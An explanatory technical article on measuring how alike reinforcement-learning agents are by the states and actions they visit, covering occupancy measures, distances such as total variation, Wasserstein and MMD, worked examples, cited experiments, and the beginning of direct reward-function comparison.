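# Comparing agents by the states they visit rather than by their rewards

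## What an occupancy measure is, and how two of them are compared

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what it has just done. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A designer writes the reward function that produces these numbers by hand or fits it to human judgements, and often gets it wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward function would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic laws against one another. Many such factors are hard to measure.

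An agent is aligned with a person if it pursues what the person wants. One way to check whether an agent is aligned with a person, or with an older agent that people already trust, is to measure how far apart their reward functions are. The other is to have both act in the same environment, record which states each one visits and what it does there, and measure the distance between the two records. The second approach is attractive mainly because it needs no reward functions, and people don't have theirs written down. It does need exact definitions of the record and the distance. The occupancy measure is the standard choice for the record. There are several candidates for the distance, and the choice among them can change which of two agents counts as closer to the person.

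### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. A run begins in state s with probability p₀(s). When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that, given s and a, the next state does not depend on anything earlier. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to each state-action pair.

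*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) uses a driving simulator in which a car drives through heavy traffic on a highway with three lanes. At each step, the agent can steer the car to either side, accelerate or brake. One of the paper's reward functions gives a reward of 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the car's three possible speeds.

A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A policy is stationary if these probabilities depend on the current state alone, whatever the time and whatever happened before. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it expects to collect,

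J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It makes early rewards count for more than late ones and keeps the infinite sum finite. Syed and colleagues set γ = 0.9 on their highway, so a car that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

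μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1, so μ is a probability distribution. Syed and colleagues leave the factor out and count discounted visits instead, which changes only the scale. Equivalently, if a run ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, μ(s, a) is the probability that its last state and action are s and a. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call the occupancy measure a policy's statistical "footprint", which is roughly right, except that later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and everything after the fiftieth carries about half of one percent. At that discount factor, an agent that copies a person faithfully for fifty steps and then behaves differently has nearly the same occupancy measure as the person. Detecting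 misbehaviour late in a run therefore requires a discount factor close to 1.

Not every distribution over states and actions is an occupancy measure, because an agent cannot be somewhere without having got there. Visits to a state at the first step come from the starting distribution. Visits at any later step come from visits one step earlier, which the environment's transitions carry forward. Adding up over time gives the flow constraint, one equation for each state s:

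Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). Zhu and colleagues describe it as conservation of mass. A two-room example shows what it rules out. Every run begins in room A, where the agent can stay or leave for room B, and nothing ever returns from B. If the agent leaves with probability q at each step, the constraint for A reads μ(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 (1 − q) μ(A) when γ is 0.9. With q = 0.5 the solution is μ(A) ≈ 0.18. With q = 1 it is 0.1, and no policy whatever can spend less than a tenth of its time in A.

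Syed and colleagues prove that the constraint is also sufficient: every non-negative μ that satisfies it is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, and the policy is easy to read off. It is

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b),

the fraction of visits to s on which the agent takes a. Their proof fixes this policy and treats the occupancies as unknowns in a system of linear equations, one per state-action pair. In the matrix of that system, each diagonal entry is larger in size than the rest of its column put together, because the probabilities in a column sum to 1 and γ is smaller than 1. A matrix with this property is invertible, so the system has exactly one solution. The policy's own occupancy measure solves it. The μ from which the argument began solves it too, so the two are the same. Stationary policies and occupancy measures therefore match one to one, and nothing about a policy's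 choices gets lost when one passes from π to μ.

An occupancy measure doesn't show what an agent would do in a state it never reaches, because the fraction that recovers the policy is zero divided by zero there. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, state that the occupancy measure determines the policy only in states that the policy visits. They call what the policy does in other states unimportant, which is fair if the environment stays the same, but less fair if the agent is later moved to one where it does reach them. For example, two agents with the same occupancy measure on a quiet highway where no child ever appeared may differ completely in what they would do about a child on the road.

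Laroche and colleagues also extend the theory to agents with memory. They prove that for any policy that depends on the history of the run, there is a memoryless stationary policy with the same occupancy measure (given a discount factor below 1, or a weaker technical condition). This is useful because people have memories. But the two policies can behave differently. Suppose an environment has a single state and two actions, "again" and "quit". One policy chooses "again" once and then quits, which requires memory of the first choice. With γ = 0.9, its discounted visits are 1 for "again" and 0.9 for "quit". A memoryless policy that chooses "again" with probability 1/1.9, about 53%, has the same discounted visits. Yet runs of the first policy always last two steps, while the second quits immediately 47% of the time.

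An occupancy measure records how often an agent visits each state, but not the order of the visits. If the order matters, as it does for a goal like "lock the door after leaving", one option is to include the relevant history in the state, so that "outside with the door unlocked" becomes its own state. Another is to compare whole runs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) does this by measuring the divergence between two policies' distributions over complete trajectories. This stricter comparison distinguishes the two policies above.

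### Return is an average over the occupancy measure

What makes the occupancy measure so useful is its relation to return. Write out the definition of J(π), replace each expected reward by a sum over states and actions, and exchange the order of the two sums:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a).

So the return is the average reward under the occupancy measure μ, multiplied by the constant 1/(1 − γ). It depends on the policy only through μ, and it is linear in μ. Two policies with equal occupancy measures therefore earn equal return under every reward function of state and action. If an evaluator finds that an agent's μ equals the person's, they can conclude that the agent does as well as the person by the person's own reward function, without knowing what that function is.

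The converse also holds if one tests every reward. If R is 1 at a single pair (s, a) and 0 everywhere else, the average reward is μ(s, a), so two policies that earn the same under all such rewards have the same occupancy measure. Agreement under one reward proves very little. Syed and colleagues had two algorithms learn from an expert (the person or policy whose behaviour serves as the standard) that drove fast and ignored collisions and the edge of the road. Under a reward for speed alone, the expert and both algorithms had a return of exactly 10. Under random mixtures of rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, the expert averaged 8.25 and the algorithms 8.84 and 9.83, so the three drove differently despite their equal returns for speed.

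Linearity also means that if an agent tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of theirs. By the match above, a single stationary policy has that same occupancy measure. The set of achievable occupancy measures therefore has no dents or holes, and one can search it with linear programming, a standard and fast method of optimisation. On a 128 by 128 grid, Syed and colleagues' linear program took 80 seconds to find a policy whose value was at least 95% of the expert's, while the two quicker variants of the earlier method took 308 and 406 seconds.

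Comparing occupancy measures takes into account where an agent's actions lead. A simpler comparison, which checks how often the agent chooses the expert's action in the states the expert visited, can miss this. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a tiny environment in which one wrong action at the first step puts the agent in a bad state that it can never leave. Suppose the expert never makes this mistake, the agent makes it with probability one in ten, and a run lasts 100 steps. Along the expert's path, the two disagree only at the first step, and only one time in ten, so their average disagreement is 0.001. But averaged over runs, the agent spends about a tenth of its time trapped, and a comparison of occupancy measures includes that time. With a penalty of 1 for the mistake and 1 for every step in the trap, the agent loses an average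 of 10 per run.

### Distances built on density ratios

Exact equality almost never happens, so the practical matter is what follows from two occupancy measures being close. Write μᴱ for the expert's occupancy measure and μ for the agent's. The gap in average reward between them is

Σ (μᴱ(s, a) − μ(s, a)) R(s, a),

and the gap in return is 1/(1 − γ) times as large. (With γ = 0.99 that multiplies everything by 100, so a small distance per step is still a serious matter over a long run.) A good distance is one that limits this gap for the rewards that could plausibly be the true one.

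The f-divergences are a family of distances based on the density ratio μᴱ(s, a)/μ(s, a), which is 1 wherever the two policies spend equal time. An f-divergence applies a convex function f to the ratio and averages the result under μ. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from expert to agent, Σ μᴱ ln(μᴱ/μ), and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between μᴱ and μ and runs from 0 to 1. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) omits the half, so its total variation is twice as large. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also an f-divergence, and it averages the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint.

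All of these compare the distributions one state-action pair at a time, so the result does not depend on whether two pairs are neighbours or at opposite ends of the map. If the expert ever visits a pair that the agent never visits, the ratio there is infinite and so is the KL divergence from expert to agent. Jensen-Shannon stays finite, but when the supports (the sets of pairs with non-zero probability) do not overlap at all, it equals its maximum of ln 2 however far apart they are. Zhu and colleagues point out that this happens early in imitation learning (training a policy from an expert's behaviour without a reward function), when the learner is mostly in places where the expert never was and most needs guidance.

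### Distances built on classes of reward

The other family, the integral probability metrics, fits the problem of unknown rewards so well that it could have been designed for it. Choose a class F of functions. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their averages that any function in F can produce:

largest value, over f in F, of | Σ μᴱ(s, a) f(s, a) − Σ μ(s, a) f(s, a) |.

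If f is a reward function, the expression between the bars is the gap in average reward, so the distance between two occupancy measures is the largest gap under any reward in the class. Swamy and colleagues build their account of imitation on this reading. If the distance is zero and the true reward is in the class, the agent performs exactly as well as the expert, whichever member of the class the true reward is. If the true reward is outside the class, doing well on every reward in the class guarantees nothing about performance on the true one. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, observe that this is why older imitation algorithms with narrow classes often fail to reproduce the expert.

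Sriperumbudur and colleagues list the classes that produce the familiar distances. If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the result is total variation (in their doubled version). For a reward function with any lower and upper limit, this gives

gap in average reward ≤ (highest reward − lowest reward) × total variation.

The bound is tight, because a reward that takes its highest value wherever the expert spends more time than the agent, and its lowest value everywhere else, reaches it exactly. A small total variation therefore limits the gap for all bounded rewards, however sharply they vary between states. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only distance that belongs to both families, apart from a trivial one that is infinite whenever two distributions differ. The other f-divergences get their guarantees through total variation. By Pinsker's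 inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence also limits the gap for all bounded rewards, though an infinite one gives no limit. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023), for example, treats imitation as the task of minimising total variation between occupancies.

*On Imitation in Mean-field Games* adds that practical algorithms tend to minimise other f-divergences, such as Jensen-Shannon, and treats total variation as a useful abstraction for analysis.

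A narrower class leads to the Wasserstein distance. Its direct definition involves no rewards at all. Think of μ as a heap of sand that someone must reshape into μᴱ, where moving a grain from one point to another costs the distance between the points. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, which is the least average distance that probability must travel. The distance between single points is the ground cost, and the user has to choose it. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the same number is also an integral probability metric. Its class consists of the functions that change by at most 1 for each unit of ground cost. If a reward function changes by at most L per unit (mathematicians call it L-Lipschitz), then

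gap in average reward ≤ L × Wasserstein-1 distance.

*How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) states this bound for returns, with the extra factor 1/(1 − γ), and uses the distance to measure how far a policy moves during training. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) turns the distance into a training objective.

The Wasserstein distance depends on the choice of ground cost. Nkhumise and colleagues add the distance between the states to the distance between the actions, which requires deciding, for example, how many metres of road are equal to one degree of steering. Zhu and colleagues show that changing the ground cost can change which points the optimal transport plan pairs up, even though both distributions stay the same. If every two distinct points are at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance is the same as total variation.

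The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a class that comes from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2w²), whose width w sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. The kernel implicitly gives each point a long list of features. MMD averages the features under each distribution and takes the distance between the two averages. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that nobody has to write the features down, because

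MMD² = E k(x, x′) − 2 E k(x, y) + E k(y, y′),

where x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution and y and y′ from the other. The corresponding rewards are those in the kernel's function space, which contains sums of bumps with the kernel's shape. Each such function has a norm, which grows as the function becomes taller or more abrupt, and the gap in average reward is at most the reward's norm times the MMD.

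With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Other kernels can miss some differences. Gretton and colleagues mention the polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. With that kernel, an agent whose speed has the same mean and variance as the expert's would get an MMD of zero, even if its extreme speeds were rarer and further from the mean.

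| Distance | Rewards it controls | Largest possible gap in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | all bounded rewards | (highest − lowest reward) × distance |
| Wasserstein-1 | rewards that change by at most L per unit of ground cost | L × distance |
| MMD | rewards in the kernel's function space | norm of the reward × distance |

The distances also differ in how many samples are needed to estimate them, which matters a lot when the expert is a person with limited patience.

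### An expert and two agents on a line

Different ways of comparing occupancy measures can give very different answers about which of two agents is more like an expert. Suppose states are positions on a line, actions play no role, and an agent can divide its time among positions as it likes. The expert spends 90% of its time at position 0 and 10% at position 1. Agents X and Y also spend 90% of their time at position 0, but X spends the other 10% at position 2 and Y spends it at position 10.

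The total variation distance is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1, for both agents. For Jensen-Shannon, the midpoint between the expert and X puts 0.05 at position 1 and 0.05 at position 2. The expert's 0.1 at position 1 is twice the midpoint's share, which contributes 0.1 ln 2 to the expert's KL divergence from the midpoint. The same holds for X at position 2. The average of the two KL divergences is 0.1 ln 2, about 0.069, and the result for Y is the same. The KL divergence from expert to agent is infinite for both agents, since neither visits position 1. X and Y are therefore equally far from the expert under all three measures.

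The Wasserstein distance separates X from Y. Turning X into the expert means moving a tenth of the probability by one unit, so the distance is 0.1. For Y, the same tenth moves nine units, so the distance is 0.9. X is also nearer under MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, though by less. The shared 90% cancels, leaving 0.1 × √(2 − 2k), where k is the kernel's similarity between position 1 and the agent's stray position. This gives about 0.089 for X and 0.141 for Y. Y's value is already the maximum, because positions 1 and 10 have practically no similarity at width 1, and an agent that strayed to position 1,000 would also score 0.141. With a width of 10, the values become 0.010 and 0.082, close to the Wasserstein distance's ratio of one to nine.

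If the true reward falls steadily with position, say R = −position, the Wasserstein distance exactly matches each agent's loss in average reward relative to the expert, which is 0.1 for X and 0.9 for Y. Suppose instead that there is a cliff at position 2, where the reward is −100, and that the reward is zero everywhere else. The expert and Y never visit position 2, so both average zero. X spends a tenth of its time there, so it averages −10.

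| | Agent X (strays to 2) | Agent Y (strays to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| KL, expert to agent | infinite | infinite |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.089 | 0.141 |
| Loss if reward is −position | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Loss if position 2 is worth −100 | 10 | 0 |

This result is consistent with all three bounds. The reward drops by 100 between positions 1 and 2, so L is 100, and the Wasserstein bound allows a loss of up to 10 for X and 90 for Y. X loses the full 10 and Y loses nothing. For the MMD bound, the smoothest function in the kernel's space that equals −100 at position 2 and zero at 0, 1 and 10 has a norm of about 135, which allows losses of about 12 for X and 19 for Y. The total variation bound is 100 × 0.1 = 10 for both. Each bound limits the loss under the worst reward in its class, but none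 guarantees that the nearer agent does better under the actual reward. If the cliff were at position 10 instead, Y would lose 10 and X would lose nothing.

The Wasserstein distance is a worse guide to lost reward when the cliff is sharper. Suppose a third agent spends its stray 10% at position 1.01, and the cliff's edge lies between 1 and 1.01. The Wasserstein distance to the expert is now only 0.001, but the agent still loses 10. Total variation is still 0.1, and its bound of 10 still holds. A ground cost that puts the two sides of the edge 100 units apart would repair the Wasserstein distance, but choosing that cost requires knowing where the edge is, which is knowledge about the reward. Choosing a distance amounts to guessing what the reward might look like. Unless the two occupancy measures are exactly equal, comparing behaviour without a reward function still requires assumptions about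 the reward.

The alternative is to compare the reward functions themselves, a problem that Gleave and colleagues studied in 2021. This requires no trained policies, and it would find the cliff even if no agent had ever stood on it. That matters because, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, an approximate reward can track the true one well wherever a trusted policy goes and differ from it by any amount where that policy rarely or never goes. However, two reward functions can differ in every entry and still make the same behaviour optimal, so the measure has to ignore differences of that kind. The comparison also requires access to both functions. A trained agent may not contain anything that could be written down as a reward function, and a person's reward function usually has to be inferred from what the person does. Ho and Ermon prove that a standard method for this inference, maximum causal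 entropy inverse reinforcement learning, is the mathematical dual of matching the expert's occupancy measure, with the inferred rewards as the multipliers that enforce the match.

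## Grid worlds and simple control tasks: comparing returns, actions and visited states

In a very small world, one can see directly whether a measure of behaviour gives a sensible answer. In *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) built three 5-by-5 grid worlds and compared two policies in each by their average returns, their actions and the states they visited. To compare actions, they added up the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. To compare states, they ran each policy for ten thousand episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish) and added up the absolute differences between the shares of time the two policies spent in each cell. This second sum is twice the total variation distance between the state occupancies.

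### Three small worlds

Agents can earn equal returns while behaving differently, because there is often more than one good way to do a task. If the start and goal are in opposite corners of a 5 by 5 grid, there are 70 shortest routes, each eight moves long. The route along the top and right edges shares only two of its nine cells with the route along the left and bottom edges. A reward for arriving quickly gives both routes the same return, but the total variation distance between their distributions of visited cells is 7/9, or about 0.78. If one route crosses a flower bed that the designer forgot to include in the reward function, the returns will still be equal.

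Comparing actions has different problems. In one of the three worlds, Kanervisto and colleagues gradually made the environment more random. Suppose the environment replaces the agent's chosen move with a random one with probability p. In each cell, the difference between the moves two policies make is then 1 − p times the difference between the moves they choose. At p = 1, both agents move at random and visit the same cells equally often, but their chosen actions differ as much as before, so the action comparison still treats them as very different.

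The doorway world produces the opposite error because, as in the inescapable trap described earlier, a single action decides where the agent spends the rest of the run. Suppose two policies differ in one of 25 cells, both agents reach that cell at their fifth time step, and one then goes through the door while the other never does. Averaged over cells, the total variation between their actions is 0.04. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the fifth step carries 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the weight, so the total variation between their state occupancies is 0.59.

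The last world contains cells that neither agent can reach. The two policies differ only in those cells, so the agents behave identically, but the action distance between the policies is large.

| World | Returns | Chosen actions | Visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random environment | equal | can differ greatly | same |
| Doorway | depends on where the reward lies | nearly the same | very different |
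| Unreachable cells | equal | very different | same |

Comparing actions only in states that matter can fix the last problem. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to reconstruct a game-playing program from its behaviour, runs the games with the original program and compares its actions with the reconstruction's in each state that arises. *RevengeBench* states in its appendix that a small average distance guarantees similar function. The doorway is a counterexample, because one wrong move at the door barely changes the average.

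*Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026) cites a weak bound on the discrepancy between two policies' state occupancies. The bound is the length of the run times the largest KL divergence between the policies' action distributions in any state. If that divergence is 0.01 and a run lasts 1,000 steps, the bound is 10. By Pinsker's inequality, this limits total variation to about 2.2, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

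Action comparisons are still common, both as penalties during training and as measures of its result. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, measures the distance between trained policies' actions at every step of 100-step runs.

### Policy supervectors

Counting visits to cells stops working when states are continuous. The state of BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, consists of 24 numbers, and dividing each into ten bins would give 10²⁴ cells. Kanervisto and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speaker recognition, where engineers summarise a voice by how it differs from an average of many voices. They call the resulting summary of an agent a policy supervector.

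They first run every policy for a number of episodes and pool all the states. They then fit a Gaussian mixture to the pooled states. The mixture describes a complicated cloud of points as a sum of K simpler, bell-shaped clusters. Each cluster k has a weight wₖ (its share of the points), a mean μₖ (its centre) and a covariance Σₖ (its spread and orientation).

They then adapt the mixture to one policy at a time. For each state sₜ that the policy visited, the mixture gives a probability p(k | sₜ) that the state belongs to cluster k. Adding these up gives nₖ, the policy's effective number of visits to the cluster, and averaging the states with these probabilities as weights gives Eₖ, the policy's own centre there. The adapted mean is

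μ̂ₖ = αₖ Eₖ + (1 − αₖ) μₖ, with αₖ = nₖ / (nₖ + r).

The constant r controls how much evidence it takes to move a mean. With r = 10, a policy that visits a cluster 90 times moves the mean nine tenths of the way to its own centre, and one that never visits leaves the mean where it was. Joined end to end, the K adapted means form the supervector. The distance between policies i and j is

d(i, j) = ½ Σₖ wₖ (μ̂ₖⁱ − μ̂ₖʲ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (μ̂ₖⁱ − μ̂ₖʲ),

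the squared gap between the two policies' means in each cluster, measured relative to the cluster's spread and added up by weight. This is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two adapted mixtures, and unlike the KL divergence it is the same in both directions.

Because the method adapts only the means, the distance depends on where a policy goes within each cluster and hardly at all on how often it goes there. Suppose the states form two well-separated clusters, a kitchen and a hallway. One agent spends 90% of its time in the kitchen and the other spends 10%, but their average state within each room is the same. The total variation distance between their state distributions is at least 0.8, yet their supervectors are identical. A room that only one agent enters also adds almost nothing to the distance, because the mean fitted there is already that agent's average, and the other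 agent, with no visits, keeps the same mean. The method can therefore miss the doorway case that motivated it. Kanervisto and colleagues note that one could also adapt the weights and covariances, but they adapt only the means so that they can use this distance formula. The problem is probably smaller when many similar policies share overlapping clusters, as in their experiments.

### Separation and stability on five control tasks

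The experiments used five standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and walking on two legs (BipedalWalker). On each task, Kanervisto and colleagues trained three agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update, and saved 100 versions of each agent during training. They measured the distances between the 100 versions three times, collecting fresh data each time.

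The experiments compare supervectors with four other summaries of visited states. One counts visits in bins, and another fits a single Gaussian, which is fast but can describe only one cluster. A third trains a discriminator (a classifier that tells one policy's states from those of all the others) and uses it to estimate a density ratio. The last compresses whole trajectories with a neural network. Only this method keeps the order of events, but training it took about ten times as long as training the discriminators, and BipedalWalker took four days on a four-core machine.

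Two policies with clearly different returns must behave differently somehow, so Kanervisto and colleagues used such pairs to test how well the supervector distance separates policies. They divided the average distance among all pairs by the average among pairs with different returns. The ratio was below 1, as it should be, unless they fitted too many clusters to too little data. On LunarLander it doubled as they went from one or two clusters to 64, so the separation became weaker. Results varied less between repetitions with more clusters and more data, and they recommend starting with 64 clusters and 100 episodes per policy. This test can't show whether the distance separates policies with equal returns, where it is most needed. Their maps of thousands of policies provide some evidence that it does, because many policies with the same average reward lie far apart.

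The distances also change as expected when training changes. PPO's clip ratio limits how far one update may change the policy. On LunarLander, the total distance between 50 successive saved versions rose from 4.5 at a ratio of 0.01 to 9.9 at 0.1 and 18.9 at 1. For advantage actor-critic, which has no such limit, the total was 29.4. The pattern was less consistent on BipedalWalker, where the distance was 23.6 at the strictest setting, at which the agent struggled to improve, and 10.7 at 0.1.

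In an experiment closer to the problem of alignment, Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert's actions from ten recorded runs, and measured how far each version was from the expert. The distance fell during training, and its correlation with the agent's return averaged −0.465, with a standard deviation of 0.297 across runs. Agents closer to the expert tended to earn higher returns, but a correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in return unexplained.

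None of these experiments tests supervectors against action comparisons, which Kanervisto and colleagues left out because their grid-world results had convinced them that such measurements were untrustworthy. Fraschini and colleagues compared action-based and state-based measurements in 2026, for a different purpose. They generated 50,000 small neural-network policies at random, kept the 5% that seemed most distinctive, and trained a network to compress these policies into a few numbers, so that an agent could later learn a new task by searching over those numbers alone. They measured both distinctiveness and the quality of the compression by visited states, where the older version of the method uses actions. On Mountain Car (a car that must rock its way up a hill) and a simple robot arm, the two versions did about equally well. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, learning failed with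 the action-based version but succeeded with the state-based one. Matching actions seems to be enough on easy tasks but to fail where small errors make the robot fall over.

### The path an agent takes during training

As training changes an agent's policy, the policy's occupancy measure changes too, forming a path through the space of occupancy measures. Nkhumise and colleagues, whose bound on returns appeared above, measure this path with the Wasserstein distance. They define the effort of sequential learning as the length of the path divided by the direct distance from the initial policy to the final one. The optimal movement ratio is the share of the path's length that brings the agent closer to the final policy. If occupancy measures were points on a line and an agent moved from 0 to 3, back to 1 and then to 4, its path would be 8 units long, including 6 units towards the final point,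 and the direct distance would be 4. Its effort would be 2, and its movement ratio 6/8.

Nkhumise and colleagues ran several learning algorithms 40 times each on a 5 by 5 grid with frequent rewards. In the predictable version of the grid, UCRL2, which explores systematically, needed 61 updates on average and had an effort of 47. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which changes its policy in small steps, needed 1,480 updates but had an effort of 9, so the two measures rank these algorithms in opposite orders. Every algorithm's effort rose when the environment's responses became random.

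| Algorithm | Effort, predictable grid | Effort, random grid | Success rate, random grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL | 23.2 | 55.4 | 92% |
| UCRL2 | 47.2 | 198 | 32% |
| SAC | 9.3 | 445 | 92% |
| DQN | 12.4 | 458 | 24% |

On the random grid, SAC followed a path more than twice as long as UCRL2's but succeeded almost three times as often. A short path may lead efficiently to a bad policy. Nkhumise and colleagues acknowledge that both measures assume the final policy is optimal, and prove that the error in the effort is small if the final policy is close to optimal.

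Long training runs are also a problem because the bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the number of updates. On Mountain Car, with over 22,000 updates, the effort was 1,619 for SAC and 1,881 for another algorithm, DDPG. Nkhumise and colleagues conclude that SAC is more efficient, but the evidence is weak because each algorithm had only five runs and the standard deviations were 189 and 500.

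### Simulated fish and live fish

Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, tested which of four computer models of a guppy behaves most like a real one. For each model, they trained a robot in simulation to lead the model fish to goals at random positions. They then tested the same policy on leading a fish back and forth between two fixed goals, both in simulation and in a tank, where it steered a plastic guppy alongside a live one for 18 trials of 15 minutes. They measured the gap between simulation and reality as the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of goals reached per trial.

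| Fish model | Mean goals, simulated | Mean goals, live | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns towards the robot | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 |
| Repels, aligns or attracts by distance | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 |
| Social forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Neural network trained on recordings | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 |

For the three hand-written models, the distance is almost exactly the difference between the means, so comparing averages would have worked just as well. Comparing whole distributions helps with the neural network, where the means differ by only 1.1 goals but the distance is 7.8, because live guppies vary far more from one trial to the next than simulated ones.

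Two finite samples from the same source nearly always differ a little, so Hocke and colleagues used a permutation test to estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce. For each model, they pooled the 36 trials, shuffled the labels "simulated" and "live" 100,000 times, and recomputed the distance each time. For every model, fewer than 1% of shuffles gave a distance as large as the real one. They also retrained each policy five times from different random starting points. The variance in goals reached between fish models was 134 times the variance between retrained policies, so luck in training doesn't explain the ranking.

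Hocke and colleagues also compared nine finer measures, such as the fish's speed and its distance from the robot, recorded 25 times a second. That gives 22,500 readings per trial and 405,000 in 18 trials, but far fewer independent observations. A fish near the robot will still be near it a twenty-fifth of a second later, and a fish that tends to follow may do so for the whole trial. A test that treated every reading as independent would find almost any difference significant. Hocke and colleagues therefore used the trial as the unit of analysis, computed the distance between each simulated trial and each live one, and took the median of the 324 results. They resampled whole trials to calculate the confidence intervals. The same caution applies to any comparison of occupancy measures, because the states within one run depend on one another.

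The neural network had the smallest gap on most of these measures too. But the robot trained on it reached 232 goals with live guppies, while the robot trained on the social-force model reached 378. The social-force model's gap was almost four times as large. Hocke and colleagues point out that a policy can work well on real fish even if the model it was trained on is unrealistic.

The same holds when the reference is an expert. Distance from the expert measures how much an agent's behaviour differs, not whether the agent does better or worse. Judging the quality of behaviour from a description of it requires more information. *π2vec*, for example, summarises policies by features of the states they are likely to visit, then fits a linear regression to predict how well unseen policies will perform. Fitting that regression requires other policies already scored on the task by a reward function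 or a human judge.

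## Comparing reward functions directly: EPIC and the maze test

A reward function ranks all policies by their return, so it shows which of two agents does better, which a distance between their behaviour does not. If the person's reward function or a good stand-in for it is available, a designer can compare it with the reward function meant for the agent and catch a mistake before any agent acts on it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the first method for comparing reward functions without training a policy.

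The usual way to check a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. But a good reward function can look bad if training goes badly, and a bad one can look good. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the person wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Comparing occupancy measures in the original environment would also miss this error.

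### Why raw differences mislead

Subtracting one reward function from another, entry by entry, is an unreliable way to compare them, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 makes every entry very different but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Dividing it by 1,000 instead gives a function that is nearly equal to its own negative everywhere, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

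Potential shaping is a less obvious change that leaves the best policies the same. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. (Rewards in this literature can depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a.)

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Designers use shaping to speed up learning, for instance by rewarding a robot for each step towards its goal. Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs, since the potential gained on entering a state is lost on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state, and no policy can influence that. The flow constraint on occupancy measures likewise implies that the average of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the same for all policies. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any other added term changes the best policies for some reward function in some environment.

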